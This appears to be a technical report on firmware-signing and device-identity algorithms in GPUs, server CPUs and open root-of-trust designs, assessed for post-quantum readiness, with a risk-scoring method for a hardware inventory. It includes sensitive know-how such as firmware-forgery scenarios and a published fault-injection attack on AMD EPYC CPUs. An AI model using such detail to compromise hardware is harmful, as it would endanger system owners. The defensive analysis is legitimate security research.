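Another of Hubbard's patches matches most of these codes to generations, assigning gh100 to Hopper and the GB10x and GB20x families to Blackwell. Tabi doesn't say what gr100 is, but the naming pattern (GH for Hopper, GB for Blackwell) strongly suggests Rubin.

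### From lengths to algorithms

RSA-3072 explains the 384-byte entries. The main part of the public key is the number n, which is 3,072 bits, or 384 bytes. A signature is a remainder after division by n, so it also fits in 384 bytes. The exponent e doesn't need to be stored if every key uses the same one, which is common.

The 96-byte and 97-byte sizes follow from P-384. An ECDSA signature on that curve consists of two 384-bit numbers of 48 bytes each, for a total of 96 bytes. The public key is a point on the curve, stored as two 48-byte coordinates plus one byte that identifies the format, for a total of 97 bytes. In the usual encoding the format byte is 04, which means that both coordinates follow in full.

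The facil.io programming library's documentation page */fio-stl/154 p384.h* gives 97 bytes for a P-384 public key in this format. The P-384 key in a certificate example from NVIDIA's API documentation is also 97 bytes long and begins with the format byte, 04. This byte is optional, which may be why the number looked odd to Tabi. Caliptra's firmware format leaves it out and stores a P-384 key in 96 bytes, according to CHIPS Alliance.

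Other common algorithms don't fit:

| Algorithm | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 |
| ECDSA on P-256 | 64 | 65 |
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 | 97 |
| ECDSA on P-521 | 132 | 133 |
| Ed448 | 114 | 57 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 2,592 |

A 768-bit RSA key would come closest. Its signatures take 96 bytes, and one common encoding puts a zero byte in front of the key, making the key 97 bytes. But researchers factored a 768-bit RSA number in 2009, and NVIDIA is very unlikely to have gone from 3,072 bits to 768.

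The lengths are the same for P-384 and less common curves of the same size, such as brainpoolP384r1, but anyone with the firmware file can test whether the key is on P-384. In the file format that Hubbard's February patch reads, the key is in a section called `publickey`. The test is to drop the first byte, split the rest into x and y, and check whether they satisfy P-384's equation, y² = x³ − 3x + b, where b is a published constant and the arithmetic is modulo a published prime. A key from another curve would almost certainly fail.

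NVIDIA includes the GSP-FMC in its driver's source code, so an outsider can repeat Tabi's measurements without owning a GPU.

NVIDIA's change from RSA-3072 in Hopper to P-384 in Blackwell improves security against ordinary computers but probably weakens it against quantum computers, because P-384 keys are much shorter. A Hopper GPU may therefore have a slightly longer useful life than a Blackwell GPU if the first quantum computers able to break elliptic curves are too small to break RSA-3072. That margin is a poor basis for planning, since the same attack would eventually break both algorithms.

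None of the five chips uses a 256-bit curve for this signature, so an owner who searched for P-256 after the December 2026 announcements would find no match among them. A search for all elliptic curves would find gb100, gb202 and gr100 but not gh100 or gb10b.

The split within Blackwell makes "Blackwell" too broad for an inventory entry. The chip names are also easy to confuse. The GB10 in the DGX Spark computer looks like a match for gb10b, but the name in that machine's driver log is GB20B, which isn't on Tabi's list. An owner who matched the two similar names would record RSA-3072 without evidence that the chip uses it.

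### Outdated labels in the kernel documentation

The Linux kernel's secure boot documentation covers both Hopper and Blackwell and describes the key and signature in the chain-of-trust message as "RSA-3K", but most Blackwell chips use a different algorithm.

A newer page in the Linux kernel documentation, *TLV Tags in Nova Firmware Images*, is closer. It gives the key and signature a maximum of 384 bytes, "(RSA-3072), but may be shorter". It still uses the RSA label and doesn't mention elliptic curves. The comments in the kernel's *fsp.rs* (2026), the part of the driver that reads these files, use the same wording for the key. According to the kernel's history log, the page was in the kernel by 21 August, eleven weeks after Tabi's email.

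Tabi's figures deserve more weight than the documentation because he reported the lengths in particular files, while the documentation gives one description for two generations. The sizes that Hubbard removed in February also support Tabi's figures for gb202, and they predate his list by at least four months.

The driver copies each signature into a 384-byte space and fills the rest with zeros. Neither an ML-DSA-87 signature nor an LMS signature as long as Caliptra's would fit. To send a post-quantum signature this way, NVIDIA would need a new message format. It has changed the format before, from version 1 on Hopper to version 2 on Blackwell. It could also put a longer signature inside the firmware image.

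### Which code makes the check

The signatures Tabi measured belong to step 3 of the boot chain, where the FSP checks the GSP-FMC. The boot ROM checks different firmware in step 1, and NVIDIA could have used another algorithm for that check.

Replaceable code probably performs the signature check in step 3. The driver waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot before sending the chain-of-trust message. By then the boot ROM has presumably handed control to the FSP's firmware, which also lets the driver read and change GPU settings. If that firmware checks the signature, NVIDIA could update it to use another algorithm, provided the FSP has enough memory and doesn't depend on a fixed circuit for the arithmetic.

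However, the FSP's firmware might pass the work to code in a ROM. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the GSP has its own boot ROM, and the GPU authenticates the GSP-FMC at some point after that ROM starts. The researchers say elsewhere that the FSP verifies the signature, but they could not observe either processor doing it. If the GSP's ROM repeats the check or performs it for the FSP, the lengths would describe a permanent check after all.

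The location of the trust anchor is also unknown. The driver sends the public key along with the signature, so the FSP must compare that key with something it already trusts, which could be a hash in the fuses, in ROM or in its own firmware. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this comparison. A hash in the firmware would be easy to replace, while one in the fuses would be permanent, although new FSP firmware could perhaps ignore it and contain a different one.

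Inferring the firmware signature algorithm from the device's certificate would have given the wrong answer for the GSP-FMC on Hopper, where the identity key is on a 384-bit elliptic curve but the firmware signature is RSA-3072. NVIDIA more plausibly used one algorithm for both firmware checks on a chip, because it could then run a single signing process. But Tabi's list is equally consistent with a boot ROM that required LMS.

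The FSP's firmware image and the security policy for the H100's FIPS certificate could narrow this down. The image must have its own signature for the boot ROM to check, and it is presumably in flash memory on the board, since the FSP starts before the driver loads. If someone can read the image and find the signature, its length would be a strong hint, but Hopper supports encrypted firmware, which might hide the signature. The security policy could help if the boot ROM is inside the module's boundary.

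The boot ROM's signature algorithm affects what an owner would have to do if P-384 or RSA-3072 were broken. Whichever algorithm the ROM used, an attacker who could forge the GSP-FMC's signature could run malicious code on the processor that manages the GPU. If the ROM's check was still sound, NVIDIA could probably repair the GSP-FMC check with an update. If the ROM also relied on a broken algorithm, the attacker could replace the FSP's firmware too, and the owner would have to replace the GPU or depend on an external root of trust.

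Attestation would offer some protection in the meantime. Forged firmware would normally produce measurements that don't match NVIDIA's reference values, and the attacker would need the device identity key to hide the mismatch. On Hopper, the attacker would have to break both RSA and an elliptic curve. If Blackwell's identity key is also on P-384, a single method of breaking P-384 would defeat both firmware signing and attestation.

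### A more direct test on Ampere

The older Ampere GPUs are easier to investigate because their boot chain has no FSP stage. According to the outline in the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2's boot ROM runs first and starts a program called Booter, which loads the GSP's main firmware. A boot ROM therefore apparently checks Booter's signature, which comes in a file that the driver loads from disk.

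A Booter file contains several signatures and a count of them, so dividing the signatures' total length by the count gives the length of each. A length of 384 bytes would point to RSA-3072, and 96 bytes would point to a 384-bit elliptic curve.

A result of 16 bytes would point to an authentication code based on AES, a symmetric algorithm. This is plausible because NVIDIA describes "AES authentication" of firmware on its GPUs since the Volta generation, which came before Ampere. Shor's algorithm doesn't break AES, but the chip has to contain the secret key. If many chips share that key, anyone who extracts it from one can approve firmware for the rest.

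The firmware file contains several signatures because Ampere chips can revoke old firmware. The driver compares the firmware's version with a value in the chip's fuses and uses the matching signature. Revocation lets NVIDIA retire a faulty release, but an owner would still have to ask whether the ROM accepts another algorithm.

### Rubin and post-quantum boot

If gr100 is Rubin, NVIDIA was still signing Rubin's GSP-FMC in June 2026 with what appears to be P-384. That doesn't rule out post-quantum boot. Tabi measured one hash, one key and one signature per chip, and a second signature could be elsewhere in the file. The boot ROM could also require LMS for the FSP's firmware. Tabi also doesn't say whether the gr100 file was a final release or an early development version.

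A claim of "post-quantum secure boot" for Rubin or a later generation might refer to an external root of trust on the board, the FSP's boot ROM or the check on the GSP-FMC. Of these, only the boot ROM has to be right when NVIDIA makes the chip. A Rubin GPU bought in 2027 could easily still be running at the end of 2031, the executive order's deadline for post-quantum signatures, so a federal buyer has good reason to get the ROM's algorithm in writing before ordering.

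### The evidence by generation

In the table below, "high" confidence means NVIDIA has stated the fact or two sources agree on it. "Medium" means the fact rests on one good source and a short inference. The ratings apply only to the algorithms listed in each row, because the boot ROM's algorithm is unknown for every generation.

| Generation and chip | Firmware signature | Device identity key | Boot ROM algorithm | Replaceability | Sources | Confidence |
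|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | Unknown; Booter's signature length would help | In fuses; type unknown | Unknown; Booter's signature length would help | Unknown | Linux kernel documentation; Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud | No algorithm to rate |
| Hopper (gh100) | RSA-3072 | 384-bit elliptic curve, probably P-384 | Unknown | Identity key fixed; GSP-FMC check probably updatable; boot ROM check unknown | Tabi; Linux kernel documentation; NVIDIA | High; medium for the exact curve |
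| Blackwell (gb100) | Probably ECDSA on P-384 | In fuses; type unknown | Unknown | GSP-FMC check probably updatable; boot ROM check unknown | Tabi; Nertney and Mandakolathur | Medium |
| Blackwell (gb202) | Probably ECDSA on P-384 | Unknown | Unknown | GSP-FMC check probably updatable; boot ROM check unknown | Tabi; Hubbard | High for the lengths; medium for the exact curve |
| Blackwell (gb10b) | Probably RSA-3072 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tabi | Medium |
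| Probably Rubin (gr100) | Probably ECDSA on P-384 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tabi | Medium |

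## What other accelerator and server chip vendors disclose

NVIDIA does not identify the boot ROM's algorithm for any GPU generation in its public documents. AMD and Intel disclose more, though mostly about their server CPUs. OpenTitan and Caliptra have the best public documentation because their developers publish the boot ROM's source code, but an outsider can rarely confirm that a particular chip contains that code.

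### The identity keys in AMD's EPYC CPUs

AMD's EPYC server CPUs contain a small security coprocessor, the AMD Secure Processor. According to AMD, it generates and protects keys and handles secure boot and firmware verification. It also signs attestation reports for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for encrypting a virtual machine's memory so that whoever runs the server can't read it. A customer checks these reports with a chain of three keys, which AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes for the Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin CPUs:

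| Key | Algorithm | What it covers | Certificate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | RSA-4096 | One product | 25 years |
| AMD SEV Key (ASK) | RSA-4096 | One product | 25 years |
| Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | ECDSA on P-384 | One chip with one set of firmware versions | 7 years |

Siena uses Genoa's ARK and ASK, so breaking either key would affect both products. A root certificate issued in 2024 would be valid until 2049, 14 years after NIST stops allowing RSA.

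The H100's identity key is in its fuses and can't change, but a VCEK changes with the CPU's firmware. AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request, and an owner can fetch one in advance for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet. AMD must therefore be able to work out a chip's future public key without contacting the chip, presumably from a secret that AMD and the chip share. In principle, both could also derive an ML-DSA key from that secret. The chip would need new code to do so, and the specification doesn't show whether the existing key-derivation code is in ROM or in updatable firmware. The outcome for device identity is therefore "unknown".

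Each VCEK certificate also includes the chip's product name and silicon stepping, such as "Milan-B0", which helps match the chip to other evidence. An owner can use this to check whether a fleet contains more than one stepping and to ask AMD which steppings a validation record covers.

Customers who rent machines may see a different certificate chain. In AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), a cloud provider requests certificates for a VLEK, and an intermediate key called the ASVK replaces the ASK. AMD issues a VLEK for a provider rather than for one chip. If many of the provider's machines share a VLEK, an attacker who broke it could impersonate any of them, so the inventory should record which chain signed a report.

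### How EPYC CPUs check firmware

None of these certificates shows how the CPU checks its firmware. AMD's FIPS security policy for Turin describes part of the process, in which permanent ROM code uses RSA-4096 to check the first firmware loaded from outside the chip. Genoa has its own security policy, which is the first document to consult for that generation.

In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin ran their own code on the security processor of older EPYC CPUs by briefly disturbing the power supply. They described a ROM that loads AMD's root key from flash memory and compares it with a hash stored in the chip. This fits AMD's statement that the ARK's public key is "bound to each device", and it suggests that one RSA key may anchor both attestation and firmware on those chips. The researchers also extracted the secrets used to derive the chips' identity keys, so they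 could produce valid VCEKs for any firmware version. An adversary with physical access to these CPUs can therefore forge their attestations without a quantum computer.

AMD's root key covers firmware that AMD signs. The server maker's boot firmware needs a further check. IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) explains that Platform Secure Boot uses a hardware root of trust to verify the first phases of that firmware, and that several major vendors fail to configure it properly. To enable it, the server maker burns a hash of its own key into the CPU's fuses, and the CPU then starts only firmware that this server maker has signed.

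An EPYC server can depend on two keys, held by different parties, to verify its firmware, and the inventory needs an entry for each. The entry for the server maker's key should also show whether the fuses are set. If they aren't, the hardware check that uses this key is off, and an attacker who can write to the flash memory may be able to replace the boot firmware without breaking any cryptographic algorithm.

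AMD appears to have added post-quantum algorithms in Venice, the sixth EPYC generation. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) lists "an enhanced root of trust with RSA-4K and post-quantum algorithms" among the chip's new features but doesn't name the post-quantum algorithms. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* also reports post-quantum cryptography in the root of trust. Both articles cover the same launch and probably rely on the same AMD presentation, so they count as one source.

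StorageReview's description doesn't make clear whether Venice's ROM requires both signatures or accepts either one. If either is enough, the post-quantum option adds little protection unless a fuse setting turns RSA off. The post-quantum algorithm might also be used in a later check rather than in the ROM's.

StorageReview also lists FIPS 140-3 Level 1 certification. A buyer should ask for the certificate number, because the certificate's security policy may answer the question, as Turin's did. Turin's certificate is dated about a year after the CPU's launch, so a buyer may have to ask for a draft of the policy. At the July 2026 launch, AMD (2026) described Venice as in production, with cloud instances and server makers' systems to follow from the fourth quarter. The ROM in those chips is therefore final, so AMD could answer the question now.

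### AMD's Instinct accelerators

Less is public about the accelerators that AMD sells alongside these CPUs. Jon Peddie Research describes AMD's Helios rack as 18 compute trays, each with one Venice-generation CPU and four Instinct MI455X GPUs. A claim that Helios has a "post-quantum root of trust" may therefore apply only to the 18 CPUs, leaving the status of the 72 GPUs unknown. A buyer would also need separate information about the rack's network cards and data processing units.

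For the MI455X, Jon Peddie Research lists a silicon root of trust, support for SPDM, and a protected execution environment that extends to input and output. AMD (2026) advertises "advanced security" for the MI400 series. Neither identifies an algorithm. AMD launched the MI455X on the same day as the Venice CPU and may have reused Venice's root of trust in it, but that is a guess, so an owner shouldn't copy the CPU's entry for the GPU.

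An owner with access to a Helios rack can try reading the GPU's identity algorithm over SPDM, but will have to get the boot ROM's algorithm from AMD, a firmware file or a validation record. Buyers also have time to ask about later products. AMD plans to ship the MI430X in the first half of 2027, and its roadmap shows the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028. AMD may still be able to change the MI600's ROM.

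### Intel's Xeon CPUs

Intel was early to announce post-quantum firmware checks in server CPUs. Intel (2026) says it introduced "quantum-resistant" microcode authentication in laptop and desktop chips in 2023 (Core Ultra Series 1) and in server chips in 2024 (Xeon 6 with P-cores). Microcode is low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out instructions, and the CPU checks that a microcode update is genuine before using it.

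That is only one of several checks. In simplified form, an Intel server with Boot Guard, Intel's feature for verifying boot firmware, starts as follows:

1. The CPU authenticates any microcode update.
2. The microcode authenticates an Authenticated Code Module (ACM), which is firmware from Intel, and the CPU runs the ACM from its internal cache.
3. The ACM checks signed lists, called manifests, from the server maker.
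4. The manifests identify the boot firmware that the server may run.

For step 3, Intel (2024) describes ACM support for LMS signatures on all manifests. A server maker can also combine LMS with the older RSA or ECDSA signature. Intel recommends this hybrid where the hash of the public key is in silicon and some server makers aren't yet ready to use LMS alone. It lists the feature as "supported" for client and server platforms, but doesn't specify which generations.

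Adopting LMS for new server models doesn't necessarily fix the old ones. If the silicon in an existing server holds the hash of an RSA key, a new ACM can't simply replace that hash. Intel doesn't explain in the paper which keys the hash covers in a hybrid manifest, or whether the server then rejects a manifest that has only the old signature. An owner has to ask the server maker, which holds the signing key and knows what it put in the silicon.

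Intel's product names are also easy to misread. The 2024 milestone applies to Xeon 6 models with P-cores (high-performance cores), but Xeon 6 also includes models with smaller E-cores. The Intel CPUs in a DGX H100 are two generations older than Xeon 6. Intel's *Securing the Future* confusingly lists the Core Ultra 200V, a laptop chip, among the server systems.

The two Intel documents also differ on progress. In the 2026 report, Intel says it has "deployed" algorithms that comply with the NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite for CPU and system-on-chip firmware, under a heading that calls the work "nearing completion". On the web page, Intel says it is still deploying them. The most likely explanation is that only some of the firmware has moved to the new algorithms. If the microcode check complies with CNSA 2.0, its algorithm should be LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87, but Intel doesn't name it in either document.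 Intel promises post-quantum algorithms throughout all new platforms only by 2030, so anyone who buys a Xeon before then should ask about each check separately.

Intel's internal rules require every product that uses cryptography to be "FIPS-certifiable" before production, which means that Intel has designed, documented and pre-tested the module to meet the FIPS requirements. Buyers could mistake this for certification, but a product can meet Intel's rule without a certificate from NIST, so there may be no public security policy to read.

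Intel's attestation uses P-256, a weaker curve than AMD's. SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, both produce reports signed with P-256 keys. The keys in the certificate chain above them are also on P-256, including the key for Intel's root certificate, which is valid until the end of 2049. Valsorda suspects that P-256 is weak, so an owner who doesn't find it in an NVIDIA GPU should still check for it in the Intel CPU's half of a combined attestation.

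This may be easier to fix than a boot ROM. On an Intel CPU, Intel-signed software derives the certified P-256 key from a secret in the processor. Intel could probably issue new software that derives a post-quantum key, certify that key, and ask customers to trust a new root. Old reports and certificates would remain forgeable, so verifiers would also have to stop accepting P-256.

Intel's CPU milestones shouldn't go into the entry for Gaudi, its AI accelerator, because Gaudi is a separate chip with its own boot process. Gaudi's open-source Linux driver supports a request that returns a signed report on the boot process and a certificate for the signing key. An owner could use it to find the algorithm used for the chip's identity, though not necessarily the algorithm used in the boot ROM.

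### Chips that cloud companies keep

Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Microsoft's Maia chips run mostly in their designers' own data centres. Customers rent access but rarely get a board whose flash memory they could read. Outsiders have evidence about NVIDIA's firmware signatures because NVIDIA distributes the firmware with a driver they can inspect. A cloud company can load its accelerators' firmware itself, and it has less reason to publish an integration manual because it has few outside server makers to support.

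The companies have published more about the security chips around their accelerators. Google described one of these chips, Titan, in 2017. Titan's boot ROM checks the chip's own firmware with public-key cryptography, and Titan then helps protect the server's boot firmware. An inventory would list Titan as an external root of trust, and a TPU that checks its own firmware would need a second entry.

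Amazon's equivalent is the Nitro system, a set of cards and chips that separate customers from the server's management functions. The security engine on Nitro cards has a FIPS certificate, and the certificate's security policy is a good place to look for how the engine checks its firmware. Amazon also documents attestation signed using the P-384 curve for Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines. The Nitro system produces that signature, so the algorithm belongs in Nitro's entry and is not evidence of how a Trainium chip proves its identity or boots.

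Microsoft's main public link to an inspectable root-of-trust design is Caliptra, which it founded with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022. Microsoft's role in Caliptra doesn't establish what is inside a Maia chip.

A customer of any of these companies could ask for the answers in a contract, or ask the provider to have a laboratory examine the ROM. An inspecting government has a harder problem. The cloud company designs the chip, signs its firmware, issues its certificates and operates it, so no separate vendor can contradict a false answer.

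### What OpenTitan's published code shows

OpenTitan's developers publish the information that other vendors leave out. The ROM of Earl Grey, the project's first chip design, checks the next boot stage in flash memory. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* requires the chip to support a hybrid of ECDSA on P-256 and SLH-DSA. Each boot image comes with the public key that verifies it.

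If the ROM enforces both signatures, an owner could reasonably keep the chip even though its algorithms are fixed. An inventory search for P-256 would still flag the chip, so once the owner has confirmed with the manufacturer that the second signature is mandatory, the entry has to show this.

Machine Herald's *OpenTitan Becomes the First Open-Source Silicon Root of Trust to Ship* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Google announcement, reports that the OpenTitan chip is in Dell Chromebooks and that Google planned to use it in data centres later in 2026. This is fair evidence that the chip has shipped in laptops, but it doesn't show that a particular server has one.

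### Signatures in each Caliptra version

Caliptra is more relevant to accelerators, because chipmakers build it into their own products. Its signature algorithms differ by version. A roadmap from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that maintains the design, gives the dates in this table:

| Version | Date | Firmware signatures | Device identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | ECDSA on P-384, alone or with LMS | P-384 |
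| 1.1 | September 2024 | Probably the same as 1.0 | Probably P-384 |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | ECDSA on P-384, with LMS or ML-DSA-87 | P-384 and ML-DSA-87 |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | ECDSA on P-384, with LMS or ML-DSA-87 | P-384 and ML-DSA-87 |

The most important change in Caliptra came between 1.x and 2.x. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification for version 1.0 includes a fuse setting called `FUSE_LMS_VERIFY`. At 0, the ROM checks only the ECDSA signature, and at 1 it also checks the LMS signature. A chipmaker could therefore ship a genuine Caliptra 1.0 chip with no post-quantum protection at boot. The version 2.1 specification lists two types of firmware manifest, ECDSA with ML-DSA and ECDSA with LMS, and none with ECDSA alone.

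A 1.0 chip with the setting at 0 may not be "selectable once", even though someone could still burn the fuse. The ROM also compares a hash of the vendor's public keys with a hash in the fuses. According to the specification's description of this step, the ROM includes the 32 LMS keys in its calculation only if LMS checking is on. Turning it on later would change the calculated hash, and the chip would stop booting unless someone could also change the fused one. Elsewhere, the same specification describes the fused hash as covering both kinds of key, without that condition. If the factory's hash covers only the ECDSA keys, the root is probably fixed, so an owner should ask the chipmaker which keys it hashed.

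The format also shows how many signatures an LMS key can make, a limit Intel had to consider for its manifests too. An LMS signature includes one hash for each level of the key's tree. Caliptra uses 24-byte hashes and reserves 360 bytes for them, so the tree has 360 / 24 = 15 levels and 2^15 = 32,768 one-time keys. A vendor with 32 such LMS keys can sign 32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576 times, and is unlikely to run out if it manages the keys properly, even if it signs many test builds.

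Caliptra may also let an owner check from outside whether LMS checking is on in a 1.0 chip. At each cold start, the ROM clears a measurement register and then extends it in several steps, each time replacing the value with a hash of the old value and new data. The first step adds a short list of settings, including `ROM_VERIFY_CONFIG`, which appears to record the LMS setting. Later steps add the vendor's public keys, the owner's public key and the firmware's hash.

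If the chip reports this register in a signed measurement and the owner has the firmware package, the owner can calculate the expected value for "ECDSA only" and for "ECDSA and LMS" and see which one matches. The other settings in the list, such as whether debugging is enabled, have few possible values, so a program can try them all. A match would be strong evidence of how the chip checks Caliptra's firmware. The method relies on the chip running the published ROM, which an outsider may be unable to confirm.

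### Which products contain Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification calls the design a "committed intercept" for AMD's server chips and the cloud chips that Google and Microsoft each develop in-house. In the chip industry, an intercept is the product generation that is meant to include a given technology. The phrase describes a commitment without specifying a chip, version or date.

A Google executive told Dark Reading that the company was building Caliptra into its own designs and working with suppliers to get it into CPUs, GPUs, network cards, management controllers and drives. That could eventually cover most of an accelerator server. Microsoft reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra since version 1.0.

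The evidence for two smaller products is more specific. Axiado describes Caliptra as part of its Trusted Control/Compute Unit, a chip for managing and securing servers. A change to QEMU, an open-source emulator, adds boot code that reads Caliptra manifests for the AST2700, a management controller from ASPEED. This suggests that the real controller uses Caliptra, since the emulator's developers would otherwise have little reason to write the code. Neither source gives the Caliptra version.

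None of this evidence shows which Caliptra version a shipped accelerator or server chip contains, though dates can narrow the possibilities a little. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1's hardware source code on 15 October 2025, and chips usually take well over a year to go from source code to volume production. A chip that shipped in 2026 is therefore more likely to contain 1.x, or perhaps 2.0, than 2.1. If it contains 1.x, the owner can't assume that it checks a post-quantum signature.

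FMC is Caliptra's abbreviation for the first replaceable firmware. The same letters appear in the `fmcSPL` field of the Turin version of AMD's VCEK certificate and in NVIDIA's GSP-FMC, but the abbreviation is too common to show that either chip contains Caliptra.

Even if a chip's Caliptra version is confirmed, its ROM could differ from the published one, because chipmakers may modify the design, according to Dark Reading. Caliptra may also not be the only root of trust in the chip. CHIPS Alliance describes it as a root of trust for measurement, and the roadmap lists "Vendor Secure Boot" as a feature of the later generation. A chip with Caliptra 1.x might check Caliptra's own firmware with LMS while another ROM checks everything else with RSA. Caliptra's ROM has a `VERSION` command, so the chipmaker can report the version, but requests go through an internal mailbox that outsiders usually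 can't reach.

### Comparison across vendors

In the table, "not disclosed" means a limited search found no public answer. For AMD, the search covered certificate specifications, security overviews and coverage of the July 2026 launch, but not firmware files. For Intel, it covered the 2024 boot paper and the post-quantum plans published in 2026. "Not searched" means the entry isn't based on a search of the vendor's documents, so the vendor may well have published the answer. This label applies to Huawei's Ascend, Gaudi and the cloud companies' accelerators.

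The confidence ratings use the same scale as the NVIDIA generations, plus "low" for trade press reports without details. For OpenTitan and Caliptra, the ratings apply to the published design, not any particular chip.

| Vendor and generation | Boot algorithm | Identity algorithm | Replaceability | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Not disclosed | 384-bit elliptic curve | Identity key fixed; boot check unknown | NVIDIA | High for identity |
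| AMD EPYC Milan, Genoa and Siena | Not disclosed in the certificate specification | P-384, certified with RSA-4096 | Unknown | AMD | High for identity |
| AMD EPYC Turin | RSA-4096 for the first outside firmware | P-384, certified with RSA-4096 | Boot check fixed, by inference; identity unknown | AMD's FIPS security policy; AMD | High for algorithms; medium for "fixed" |
| AMD EPYC Venice | RSA-4096 and an unnamed post-quantum algorithm | Not disclosed | Unknown | StorageReview; ITdaily | Low |
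| AMD Instinct MI455X | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; readable over SPDM | Unknown | Jon Peddie Research; AMD | No algorithm to rate |
| Intel Xeon 6 with P-cores | Unnamed post-quantum algorithm for microcode; LMS available for manifests | P-256 | Boot checks unknown; identity probably updatable | Intel; Intel; Intel's certificates | High for post-quantum microcode check; medium for the rest |
| Intel Gaudi | Not searched | Not searched; readable through the driver | Unknown | Gaudi's Linux driver | No algorithm to rate |
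| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium, Microsoft Maia | Not searched | Not searched | Unknown | None | No algorithm to rate |
| Huawei Ascend | Not searched | Not searched | Unknown | None | No algorithm to rate |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | ECDSA on P-256 with SLH-DSA | Not searched | Boot algorithms fixed | OpenTitan | High |
| Caliptra 1.0 | ECDSA on P-384, alone or with LMS | P-384 | Fixed or selectable once, depending on the fused hash | CHIPS Alliance | High for algorithms; medium for replaceability |
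| Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1 | ECDSA on P-384, with LMS or ML-DSA-87 | P-384 and ML-DSA-87 | Fixed, or selectable once if a key slot is free | CHIPS Alliance; CHIPS Alliance | High for algorithms; medium for replaceability |

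## Ranking, updating and protecting the inventory

After finishing the inventory, an owner has to decide which entries to deal with first. Most signatures in a 2026 fleet use RSA or elliptic curves, so ranking entries by algorithm strength would help little. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA, in its December advisory, told operators to triage equipment they can't patch and stressed that replaceability matters as much as strength.

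### A score for each root

One workable method combines what a key protects, whether anyone can replace its algorithm, how long the device will stay in service, and how sure the owner is of the entry:

score = reach × (p × F + (1 − p) × U)

- *Reach* is a weight for what one broken key would expose. It could be 10 for a vendor's firmware verification key, which covers a whole product generation, 3 for a key the owner has installed across its own fleet, and 1 for the identity key of a single chip.
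- *p* is the probability that the algorithm is quantum-vulnerable and nobody can change it.
- *F* is the number of months the device will stay in service after the algorithm becomes unsafe.
- *U* is the number of months after that date before an update could replace the algorithm. It can't exceed F.

The part in brackets is the expected number of months the device would rely on a broken algorithm. The weights for reach are a matter of judgement, but there is a precedent for taking reach into account. Chrome will stop trusting P-256 in intermediate certificates but, as Garrett notes, will still accept it in the certificates of individual sites, where a broken key exposes less.

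The owner can take p from the inventory. In the record for the fictional Tern 1, the firmware verification key is "fixed" with a confidence of 0.8, so p is 0.8. The identity key is "updatable" with a confidence of 0.6, which leaves a probability of 0.4 that it is fixed. An "unknown" entry also needs an estimate, because a spreadsheet will usually sort a blank cell to the bottom, below roots the owner knows to be safe.

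F depends on when the algorithm becomes unsafe, and nobody outside a few companies and governments knows how close that is. Valsorda thinks 256-bit curves are probably broken already. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident from the same advisory, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the list would have been the same without a new attack. Hurst adds that owners can know what to do without settling the question. To rank entries, they can calculate the scores for several possible dates and see which entries stay near the top.

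The score works best for comparing keys that use the same algorithm. Comparing P-256 with RSA-2048 also requires an estimate of how hard each is to break, and Garrett had no such estimate for P-256.

### An accelerator delivered in December 2026

Suppose an owner takes delivery of three accelerator models on 1 December 2026 and plans to run them until 1 December 2032. All three are in high-impact federal systems, which must use post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The first has an elliptic-curve root that the vendor confirms is fixed. The second has a root that the vendor says an update can change. The third model's vendor won't say what its boot ROM checks.

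The fixed model will be out of compliance for its last 11 months, so it loses about 15% of its 72 months of service if the owner retires it on time. If the owner decides in 2031 to keep it for two extra years, it will be out of compliance for 35 months. Ivezic dates NIST's deprecation of elliptic curves to the end of 2030, 23 months before the planned retirement, though the user may still accept the risk until 2035.

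An attack may arrive before or after the deadline. *Two Clocks*, by Arqit, which sells quantum-safe encryption, makes this distinction. To calculate scores, suppose that a practical attack on elliptic curves arrives on 1 December 2028, so F is 48 months. Suppose also that a vendor needs six months to deliver an update where one is possible, and that the owner sets p at 0.7 for the undisclosed root.

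| Root | p | Expected months exposed | Score with a reach of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by signed vendor statement | 0.95 | 0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × 6 = 45.9 | 459 |
| Undisclosed | 0.7 | 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 6 = 35.4 | 354 |
| Updatable, by signed vendor statement | 0.05 | 0.05 × 48 + 0.95 × 6 = 8.1 | 81 |

The 0.7 is a guess, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. Even at 0.2, the undisclosed root would score 144 and still rank above the updatable one. The weight for reach matters more. An identity key in fuses, with a reach of 1 and a p of 0.95, scores 46, below all three firmware keys. If the owner lowered the weight for firmware keys from 10 to 3, the updatable one would score 24 and fall below the identity key. An inspecting government might choose such weights, since one chip with a forged identity could be enough to hide a diversion.

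The owner doesn't have to start with the highest-scoring entry. Replacing the fixed accelerators requires a budget and may take years, while asking the third vendor a question takes an afternoon and could raise or lower its entry's ranking a lot. The owner should ask now and set a date, such as the end of 2029, after which it will treat the root as fixed and budget for a replacement.

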